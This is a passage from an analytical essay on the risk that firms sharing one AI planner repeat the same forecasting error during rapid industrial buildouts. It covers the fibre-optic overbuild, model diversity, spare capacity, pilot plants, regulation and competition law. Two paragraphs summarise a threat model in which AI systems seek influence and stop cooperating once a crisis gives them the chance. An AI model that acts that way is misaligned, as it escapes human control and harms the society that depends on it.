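The declaration is one side's evidence in a legal dispute, and the power shortfall Bryant reported suggests the high forecasts may still prove right. But Chuck Ross (2026) reports in *Galloping growth or dot-com deja vu* that the US Energy Information Administration has lowered its forecast of demand growth for 2026. Nobody will know for several years which side made the larger error, and by then many of the plants will be under construction.

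### The fibre-optic overbuild

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies, analysts and government agencies repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth in a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year (*Internet growth*). Over two years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 158, while the rate he found would multiply it by about four.

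More than a dozen companies built expensive networks based on the claim, according to a press report reproduced in Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. Odlyzko later put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, in a statement quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). In the talk *Internet growth myths*, he expected the surplus to last a long time, even with traffic doubling every year. At that rate, a network with room for ten times the current traffic takes more than three years to fill.

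The figure seems to have come largely from one company. In a message to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) explained that executives at UUNET, a large internet carrier, had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. Other people mistook this for traffic on the whole internet, so they treated the speed of building as evidence of the demand that was supposed to justify it.

If a carrier had checked the claim against its own traffic and found that traffic was only doubling each year, its managers might have concluded that they were losing customers to faster-growing rivals. They would have had to pool data with those rivals to find out whether that was true or the claim was wrong.

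Not everyone in the industry believed the claim. In *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years* (2010), Odlyzko wrote that people perceived it in very different ways. Some companies may have built because their competitors were building, so the overbuild probably involved herding as well as reliance on a shared figure.

### Agreement that confirms nothing

Agreement among firms that share a planner adds almost nothing to their forecast, as in the earlier example of the nineteen expanding competitors. The spread of their plans can also mislead an outsider. Suppose each plan has a standard error s and the errors have a correlation r. The plans then differ from their own average by a standard deviation of about

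s√(1 − r)

If each firm's forecast has a standard error of 20%, and the errors have the correlation of 0.91 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between answers from one model, the firms' plans would differ by only 6%. A bank that collected plans from twenty such firms might conclude that demand was easy to predict, but the average of the plans would have a standard error of about 19%. With a correlation of 0.3, the plans would differ by about 17%, yet their average would have a smaller error, 11.6%. A higher correlation therefore makes the forecasts look more certain while making their average less reliable.

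An opinion that seems independent can also come from the same source. Some consultants deferred to NERC's demand forecasts because NERC had better access to utilities' own estimates, according to *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004). Their choice was reasonable, but an investor who hired one of them to check NERC's forecast would not have received an independent estimate.

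### Orders that confirm the plan

Sales are a better test when the orders come from final customers, who are risking their own money. But in a self-expanding buildout, much of each stage's output goes into expanding the other stages. Chip plants buy machines because data centres plan to expand, utilities build power plants for both, and the makers of all this equipment expand too. If all of them follow the same planner, their orders show only that they are carrying out the plan.

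Suppose a company sells 100 units, of which 85 go to other stages that are expanding and 15 serve final customers. If final demand is a third lower than the planner expected, total sales fall by only 5%, which could easily be an ordinary bad month.

The speed of the buildout makes this worse. Suppose machines last ten years and capacity has long been growing at a steady rate, doubling every T years. The machines that wear out this year are the ones that firms bought ten years ago, so replacements make up a share of current machine sales equal to

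2^(−10/T)

Replacements account for 71% of machine sales if capacity doubles every 20 years, 25% if it doubles every five years, and only 0.1% if it doubles every year. In the fastest case, almost all of a machine maker's orders depend on the belief that the expansion will continue. The maker would see no warning of an error in its order book, and it would lose almost all of its sales if the expansion stopped.

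These calculations are idealised, and no real industry has planned this way. Firms can also look past their own customers to final sales. As the bullwhip calculations showed, sharing that data removes some of the distortion, but a planner can still misread what it means for the future.

### How much an industry builds before it notices

Suppose an error enters the plan when capacity is C, and firms discover it after a delay of D years. If capacity doubles every T years, it has grown to C × 2^(D/T) by then. The share built after the error entered is therefore

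1 − 2^(−D/T)

| Delay before firms discover the error | Doubling every year | Every three years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 11% | 7% |
| 18 months | 65% | 29% | 19% |
| 3 years | 88% | 50% | 34% |

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which is the fastest case in the table. Current industries generally grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average, but production of humanoid robots has been doubling about every six months, from a very small base.

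The formula gives the share of capacity that the error could have affected, which is often much larger than the share wasted. If a planner overestimates demand by 20%, most of the new capacity is still useful. If it specifies a component that fails after two years, firms may have to repair every plant they built in the meantime. In the electricity buildout, for example, about a third of US generating capacity in 1982 dated from after 1973 (leaving out plants that closed), but much of it met demand that had continued to grow.

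The exposed share depends only on the ratio of the discovery delay (D) to the doubling time (T), so faster growth does not raise it if firms discover errors proportionately faster. The share is 19% with an 18-month delay and a five-year doubling time. An industry that doubles every year would have to find the error in 3.6 months to keep the share at that level.

Some parts of the delay would probably shrink, because automated factories could finish test plants sooner and AI systems could analyse the results within hours. Other parts depend on time passing. Winter demand on a power grid peaks only once a year, and engineers can only partly simulate how a new material will age over three years of use. After firms discover the error, they also have to cancel or change existing orders, and construction continues until they do.

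### Whether a shared error could stall AI-directed growth

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how AI could speed up physical production. AI systems would first direct human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work in factories that build more robots. They estimate that with current physical technology, such factories could double in number about once a year. Very small machines might eventually copy themselves far faster.

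Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a heavily automated society could break down. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, which worsens the disturbance and pushes other systems further from the conditions in which they were trained, so those fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and expects that society will eventually be unable to recover from one. But his scenario involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating once a crisis gives them the opportunity. A planner with a bad forecast has no such aim, so the scenario is not evidence about how likely planning errors are.

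The argument that an honest shared error could stall AI-directed growth works only if four premises are all true: there are few independent planners, they make errors that matter, firms discover these errors late, and reversing them is costly.

#### Few independent planners

Firms have a reason to buy the most accurate planner available, and in British finance a few suppliers already account for much of the market. But a buildout worth trillions of dollars also gives rivals a strong reason to develop other forecasts and bet on them. In the dispute over electricity in the Northwest, organisations with different interests already publish very different numbers.

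This objection is convincing against the idea that one planner will direct everything. But the 1970s utilities made the same mistake with many separate planning departments, so the risk depends on how much the planners' errors overlap. In the study of Fermi problems, errors overlapped heavily even between different AI models, although firms' private data could make real planners more diverse.

#### Errors that matter

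Better planners make smaller errors, which can compensate for a lack of variety among planners. If AI cut a shared planner's standard error from 20% to 10%, the chance that a stage falls at least 20% short would drop from 16% to about 2%.

Fast growth also uses up surplus capacity quickly. Demand that doubles every five years catches up with a 20% surplus in 16 months, while demand that doubles every year catches up in about three months. A moderate overestimate of demand would therefore hardly stall an economy growing that fast.

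Small errors in a forecast growth rate become large errors in capacity. If a plan assumes that demand doubles every 12 months, but it actually doubles every 14, the plan will overestimate demand by about 35% after three years. Shorter construction times would reduce this problem, because planners would not need to forecast as far ahead. Errors that growth does not absorb, such as a wrong technical figure or a constraint missing from the plan, are more serious. More demand does not fix a faulty design, and a missing grid connection becomes a tighter limit as the industry grows.

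Past accuracy is only limited reassurance, because the planner would be forecasting an economy unlike any in its training data. The utilities had a similar problem when they forecast demand under price rises that their trend lines did not cover.

#### Late detection

AI planners could revise their forecasts every day and draw on sensors in every factory. Such data would already have exposed some current errors. E3's *Large loads and data centers* reports that many data centres end up using far less electricity than they requested. Forecasts based on metered consumption instead of applications should therefore be more accurate.

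However, the utilities' error persisted even though they published new forecasts every year. Their metered sales showed that growth had dropped, but they took the drop for an anomaly. Even daily revisions can leave a plan wrong if the planner interprets every new figure through the same mistaken assumption.

By 1979, NERC's expected growth rate had fallen five times in a row, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A forecaster who watched for such runs might have suspected a bias after six years instead of eleven. An AI system could run this check automatically, but a new industry that doubles every year might not have six comparable forecasts to examine.

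Christiano also argues that if people become good at stopping small failures involving influence-seeking systems early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to act. The same could happen with planning errors. Engineers who quickly fix minor shortages may have little reason to question the forecast that caused them until a major shortage occurs.

#### Costly reversal

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, includes the idea that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. Nobody needs a factory to last 40 years if a better one will replace it in two. Firms could also convert buildings, power lines and general-purpose robots to other uses, so a mistaken plan would waste less than today.

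The detection formula supports this objection, although the percentages make that hard to see. Suppose all the capacity built during an 18-month delay is useless. If capacity was doubling every year, the industry loses 65% of its total. But if it can resume growing at the same rate, it will regain its former size in another 18 months. The error sets the industry back by the length of the delay, however fast it was growing.

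That calculation assumes that growth resumes at the same rate, which may not happen if the industry has used up scarce materials or lost its skilled workers or its lenders' confidence. The American utilities lost their lenders' confidence, for reasons that included inflation and their own overbuilding. At the start of the 1970s, almost 80% of them had one of the two highest credit ratings. By 1981, when they needed to borrow heavily to finish their plants, none had the highest rating and fewer than a quarter had the next one.

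Utilities also became unwilling to order more reactors. They cancelled or indefinitely postponed all 13 they had ordered after 1975, and they ordered none between 1978 and the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report. Rising costs and regulation contributed to the halt, so a forecasting error alone might have caused a shorter one. If lenders similarly lost confidence in AI-planned factories, construction could stay stalled long after the error was found.

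## What reduces the shared risk and what it costs

Because firms may take years to find a shared planning error, they have reason to limit its damage in advance. They can make their planners' errors less alike by using different models, different data or deliberate randomness. They can also accept the errors and keep spare capacity, or build in stages and check the plan as they go. Nobody has tested these remedies in an industrial buildout, so the estimates of their costs and benefits come from theory, simulations and worked examples.

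### Different models for different firms

An ensemble gives every firm the average of several models. Alternatively, each firm can use a single model that differs from other firms' models. This reduces accuracy somewhat, because firms that do not use the best model make larger errors of their own.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) worked out when that sacrifice is worthwhile for farms that follow software's advice on fertiliser. A farm that uses the wrong amount bears its own loss. If thousands of farms make the same mistake, their total use is wrong too, which can damage the environment or disturb the fertiliser market. Society's loss in the model is therefore the average of the farms' squared errors plus λ times the square of their average error, where λ expresses how much an error in the total matters.

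Each farm's error has a part common to all users of the same model and a part of its own. The common part makes up a fraction ρ of the error's variance. Suppose a fraction x of the farms use a weaker model with error variance r₂, and the rest use the best model, with variance r₁. The average squared error is

(1 − x)r₁ + xr₂

With many farms, their own errors cancel in the total and only the common errors remain. If the two models' common errors are independent, the cost of the error in the total is

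λρ[(1 − x)²r₁ + x²r₂]

Now start with every farm on the best model and move a very small fraction x to the weaker one. The average squared error rises by x(r₂ − r₁). The cost of the error in the total falls by about 2xλρr₁, since x² is negligible. The move therefore reduces society's loss when

λ > (r₂ − r₁)/(2ρr₁)

With error variances of 1.0 and 1.1 and a common part of 25%, the threshold is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. At a weight of 1, society's loss is smallest when about 38% of firms use the weaker model. Compared with all firms using the better model, this split raises the average firm's squared error by 3.8% but lowers the squared error of the total by 46% and society's loss by 6%.

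In a buildout, the next stage depends mostly on the total, so λ could be well above 0.2, but nobody has estimated it. Two models' common errors are also unlikely to be independent. In the study of Fermi problems, errors correlated at 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. With those correlations and the same two variances, the threshold is about 0.17, and at a weight of 1 about 36% of firms should use the weaker model. However, this would reduce the squared error of the total by only 13% and society's loss by only 4.5%.

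Belgaid applied the method to five Moroccan cereal crops, choosing among the three most accurate models for each. He allowed the farms' average squared error to rise by at most 10%.

| Crop | Error variance of the second-best model, relative to the best | Share of farms that keep the best model | Reduction in society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silage maize | 1.2 times | 57% | 42% |
| Grain maize | 1.6 times | 82% | 21% |
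| Rainfed wheat | 2.0 times | 90% | 12% |
| Rainfed barley | 2.1 times | 91% | 11% |
| Irrigated wheat | 2.2 times | 92% | 11% |

Dividing the farms equally among the three models would have raised their average squared error by 23% to 99%, depending on the crop. Using a variety of models would have reduced accuracy least for silage maize, where the second-best model was nearly as good as the best.

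These gains depend heavily on assumptions. Belgaid set λ at 20 and ρ at 25% without measuring either, and he assumed that different models' common errors were independent. When he raised their correlation to 0.5, the gains fell to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 or more they almost disappeared. The models' task was also unusually easy, since they were reproducing an existing fertiliser service's advice, which Belgaid did not compare with actual harvests.

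Using different models doesn't correct an error that all of them make, such as leaving out the limit on grid connections. Mixing vendors helped little in the simulated freight market for a similar reason.

### Training models to fail separately

A vendor might instead train a separate model for each customer from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether such models can each be accurate yet rarely all fail on the same case. Training involves random choices, so retraining with new ones can correct a mistake caused by an unlucky choice. A mistake that comes from the data is likely to recur in every retrained model.

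The paper's main theorem covers training methods whose results depend little on which sample of data they receive. Suppose that two models trained with the same random choices, but on different samples, disagree about a given case with probability at most u. Suppose also that a single model gets the case wrong with probability q, which must be below one half. Then k models retrained on one sample all get it wrong with probability at most

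(2q + √u)^k

This bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √u of samples. If q is 5% and u is 1%, then on at least 90% of samples, five retrained models all fail together at most 0.03% of the time. Five copies of one model would all fail together 5% of the time.

Methods this stable need an amount of data that grows roughly as 1/u² or faster, a factor of about 10,000 when u is 1%. Training each of the five models on its own sample takes only five times as much data as training one, and the probability that all five fail is then 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The paper therefore recommends separate samples unless a vendor needs the stability for some other reason.

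A vendor with no new data could train two models on separate halves of the data it has. Under idealised conditions, the chance that both fail is lower than the chance that one model trained on all the data fails. This is useful for backups, where one correct model is enough, but it does not make an industry's total more accurate. If the variance of a forecast's error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, dividing the data among twenty firms makes each firm's variance twenty times as large, and averaging across the firms only brings it back to its original level.

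There are some failures that no training method can prevent. Suppose one past construction project in a thousand ran into a limit on grid connections. A random sample of 1,000 projects has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case no model trained on it can learn about the limit. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 projects. The paper proves that a data requirement of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case, however many models the vendor trains. For a buildout larger than any before it, the records of past projects may contain no such case.

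A shared foundation model limits retraining in the same way. Suppose a foundation model has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes every planner built on it fail. Five planners built on it then have a 10% chance of all failing. If each used a separately trained foundation model with the same 10% chance of an independent blind spot, the chance of all five failing would be 1 in 100,000. Customising a planner for each customer does not remove the blind spot, and training a new foundation model costs far more than customising an existing one.

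### Data that competitors do not have

A firm can also collect its own evidence, for example by surveying its customers or metering their usage. Suppose the shared planner's forecast has a standard error of 20%, and each of the 20 firms in a stage runs a survey with a standard error of 40%. Assume the survey errors are independent of one another and of the planner's error.

A firm's forecast is most accurate when the firm weights its survey at 20% and the planner at 80%. The firm's own error then falls from 20% to 17.9%, and the error in the stage's total falls from 20% to 16.1%. The error in the total would be smallest, at 8.2%, if the firms weighted their surveys at 83%. But each firm's own error would then be about 33%, so no firm would choose that weight for itself.

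Even rough data from independent customer surveys can be worth more to an industry than to the firms that pay for it. The benefit disappears if the surveys are not really independent. If customers tell every firm that they plan to expand, and they are all too optimistic, twenty surveys will repeat the same mistake.

### Deliberate randomness

Random changes to a capacity plan do not reduce the shared risk. If every firm follows the same forecast and adds a random amount of its own, the shared error remains in the total and the random amounts add a little more error.

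Choosing at random can help when each option has limited capacity. In the earlier example, two firms raised their expected number of deals from 0.9 to 1.4 by splitting up between a supplier with a 90% chance of being able to deliver and one with a 50% chance. If the firms cannot coordinate, they do best if each approaches the more reliable supplier with a probability of about 64%. This gives 1.08 deals on average, but both firms will approach the less reliable supplier about 13% of the time.

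Ordinary software should probably make the random choice, since the language models in Chong and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored their private random numbers.

Random choices can also restore some of the exploration that an industry loses by sharing a planner. The planner could assign one firm in twenty cooling equipment that it no longer recommends, but that firm would need compensation for taking the risk.

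### The price of slack

Spare capacity protects against a forecast that is too low, whatever caused the error. Suppose a stage needs 100 units of capacity and its 20 firms have forecasts with a standard error of 20%. If errors follow a bell curve, the stage must add 1.645 times the standard error of its total forecast to have enough capacity 95% of the time. That is about 33 extra units if all the firms share one error and about 7 if their errors are independent.

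| Correlation between firms' errors | Extra units to have enough 95% of the time | Extra units to have enough 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 8 |
| 0.59 | 26 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 12 |
| 1 | 33 | 13 |

How much slack is worthwhile depends on the cost of a shortage relative to the cost of idle units. To keep its total cost low, an industry should aim to have enough 95% of the time only if a missing unit costs 19 times as much as an idle one. If it costs three times as much, the industry should aim for 75%.

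The figures apply if the firms add a fixed number of units. If they add a percentage of the forecast instead, the margin is smallest when the forecast is too low, which is when they need it most. With one shared error, the margin would have to be 49% rather than 33% to give the same protection.

Adding spare capacity at only one stage of a buildout achieves little, because the stage with the least capacity limits the industry's output. With one planner for all five stages, each stage needs 33 extra units for the industry to deliver 100 units 95% of the time. If all 100 firms make independent errors, each stage needs only about 10 extra units.

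Slack makes an overestimate more expensive because the extra capacity stands idle along with the rest of the unneeded capacity. Slack also fails if the planner has left out a constraint. For example, spare chip plants do not help when the grid cannot connect the data centres that would use the chips.

### Pilot plants and building in steps

A pilot plant lets firms pay to learn whether a process works before they commit to the full buildout. Suppose the firms at one stage plan to build 100 units with a new process, at a cost of 1 per unit. Each unit earns 1.5 over its life if the process works and nothing if it fails. With a 30% chance of failure, building everything at once brings an average profit of 5 (0.7 × 150 − 100).

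Now suppose a pilot costs 5, takes a year and shows for certain whether the process works. The delay reduces the full buildout's earnings by 10%, to 135. The firms build only if the pilot succeeds, so their average profit is 19.5 (0.7 × 35 − 5). In this example, the pilot is worthwhile if the process has more than about a 17% chance of failing.

A single pilot can answer the question for every firm that uses the same process, but no firm may want to pay for it. Knowing the result before building raises the value to the industry from 5 to 24.5, a gain of 19.5 before subtracting the pilot's cost of 5. If 20 equal firms share that gain, each gets slightly less than 1, which is less than the cost of building the pilot alone. Each firm would rather let a competitor build it, so the industry may need a joint project or public money. A shared planner has an advantage because it can pass the result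 to all its users at once.

A pilot plant cannot show how much customers will buy, so firms that are unsure of demand can instead build part of the capacity and decide on the rest later. Suppose customers are equally likely to want 60 units or 100, and firms will know which after a year. Building 100 units immediately leaves an average of 20 idle. Firms that build 60 first have no idle units, but half the time they must build another 40 a year late, perhaps at a 10% higher cost per unit. Waiting is cheaper if a unit's profit in that year is less than 90% of the original cost of building it.

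Most factories take years to earn back their cost, so waiting would often be worthwhile in an industry like today's. In an economy that doubled every year, capital would have to earn back about its full cost each year, so waiting would be harder to justify and firms would need much faster tests.

Some companies already commit in steps. Amazon, for example, buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens. But this flexibility can shift the loss to another stage, because a supplier may have built a plant for an order that the customer later decides not to place. AEP Ohio took the opposite approach by setting stricter requirements for grid applicants. Asking customers to commit earlier also shows which of them are serious.

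Small tests miss errors that appear only at scale. One pilot plant can get a transformer and a grid connection without trouble even if a hundred plants could not.

### Why firms may not act alone

Using a less accurate model, surveying customers or building a pilot helps the whole industry, but the firm that does it bears the cost. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies the same conflict in banking. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many assets, but if all banks do this in the same way, they hold the same assets and are more likely to fail together.

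Diversifying can make each bank safer but a joint failure more likely. Suppose two banks can invest in two unrelated assets, and a bank that holds only one of them has a 5% chance of failing. If each bank divides its money equally between the assets, its chance of failure drops to 1%, assuming losses follow a bell curve. But the banks then have identical holdings, so they fail together 1% of the time. If each holds a different asset, both fail only 0.25% of the time. A regulator should prefer separate holdings only if a joint failure does more than about 13 times as much harm as a single one.

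In their models of banks, Beale and colleagues found that exposure to risk and differences between the banks' holdings largely explained the expected cost of multiple failures. They suggested that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. A similar reward could encourage firms to use less common planners, but the regulator would have to know how strongly the planners' errors are correlated. Paying firms merely to change vendors could leave them with less accurate forecasts and the same shared mistakes.

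Measuring that correlation requires data from many firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this problem among members from banks, technology companies and research institutes, whose views are their own and not the Bank's policy. The members distinguished an outage, whose effects can spread within minutes, from correlated errors, which may spread slowly and become visible only when somebody compares firms. They also recommended war games to simulate possible failures. For a buildout, a public body could collect firms' capacity forecasts in confidence and later compare them with what happened, although this would take years and add to firms' paperwork.

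### Oversight of critical suppliers

The United Kingdom now supervises some of the suppliers that many financial firms share. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can then gather information from the supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it.

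The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more in November. Of the nine, BlackRock is probably the most like a supplier of a shared planner, because it provides its investment-management platform, Aladdin, to other financial institutions.

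This oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It would not necessarily catch a shared forecasting error, because a planning model could run without interruption and still give every customer the same inflated forecast. Financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers, but a single firm cannot see how closely its errors match its competitors'.

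None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, even though a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of important ("high-materiality") systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The European Union may act first. Officials there expect specialist AI developers to come under direct supervision through the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

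Supervision also costs money, and British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover it, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A similar regime for buildouts would need new powers, because the British one covers only services to the financial sector.

### Competition law

A shared planner could avoid some errors if it had access to every firm's plans. It could detect that twenty firms were about to fill the same gap and recommend that some of them wait. Showing carriers' remaining capacity had a similar benefit in the freight simulation. But competitors that coordinate their output through shared software may break competition law, because restricting output can raise prices.

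American cases about pricing software suggest where the limits might be. RealPage had access to a large amount of confidential data and sold software that gave landlords daily rent recommendations. When the US Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, it stressed that competing companies must set prices independently. Fortune (2025) reported that the proposed terms, which still needed a judge's approval, would let RealPage train its software on non-public data only if the data were at least a year old.

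Such a rule would make a capacity planner less useful in a fast-moving industry. If demand doubles every year, year-old data describe a market half the current size. A public agency could reduce the problem by publishing industry totals, which would show how much firms plan to build without revealing any one firm's plans.

Competitors may have more freedom if they only buy the same software. Judge Carlos Bea (2025), writing for a US appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, held that hotels' independent decisions to license the same pricing software, followed by higher prices, were not enough to require antitrust scrutiny. Courts that dismissed similar hotel cases also gave weight to the fact that plaintiffs had not claimed the software used competitors' confidential information, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

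The hotel case is also the closest of these to a dispute about capacity. The plaintiffs claimed that the software's recommendations raised prices and reduced the number of occupied rooms, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), which asked the court to reconsider. A planner that led all chip makers to build less could draw a similar complaint, though it is uncertain how courts would treat it.

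Competition law is poorly suited to preventing honest planning errors. It covers agreements and conduct that weaken competition, and firms that independently buy the same planner may have done nothing unlawful if they all build too little. If they all build too much, prices fall and customers benefit for a while, so a competition authority has even less reason to intervene.
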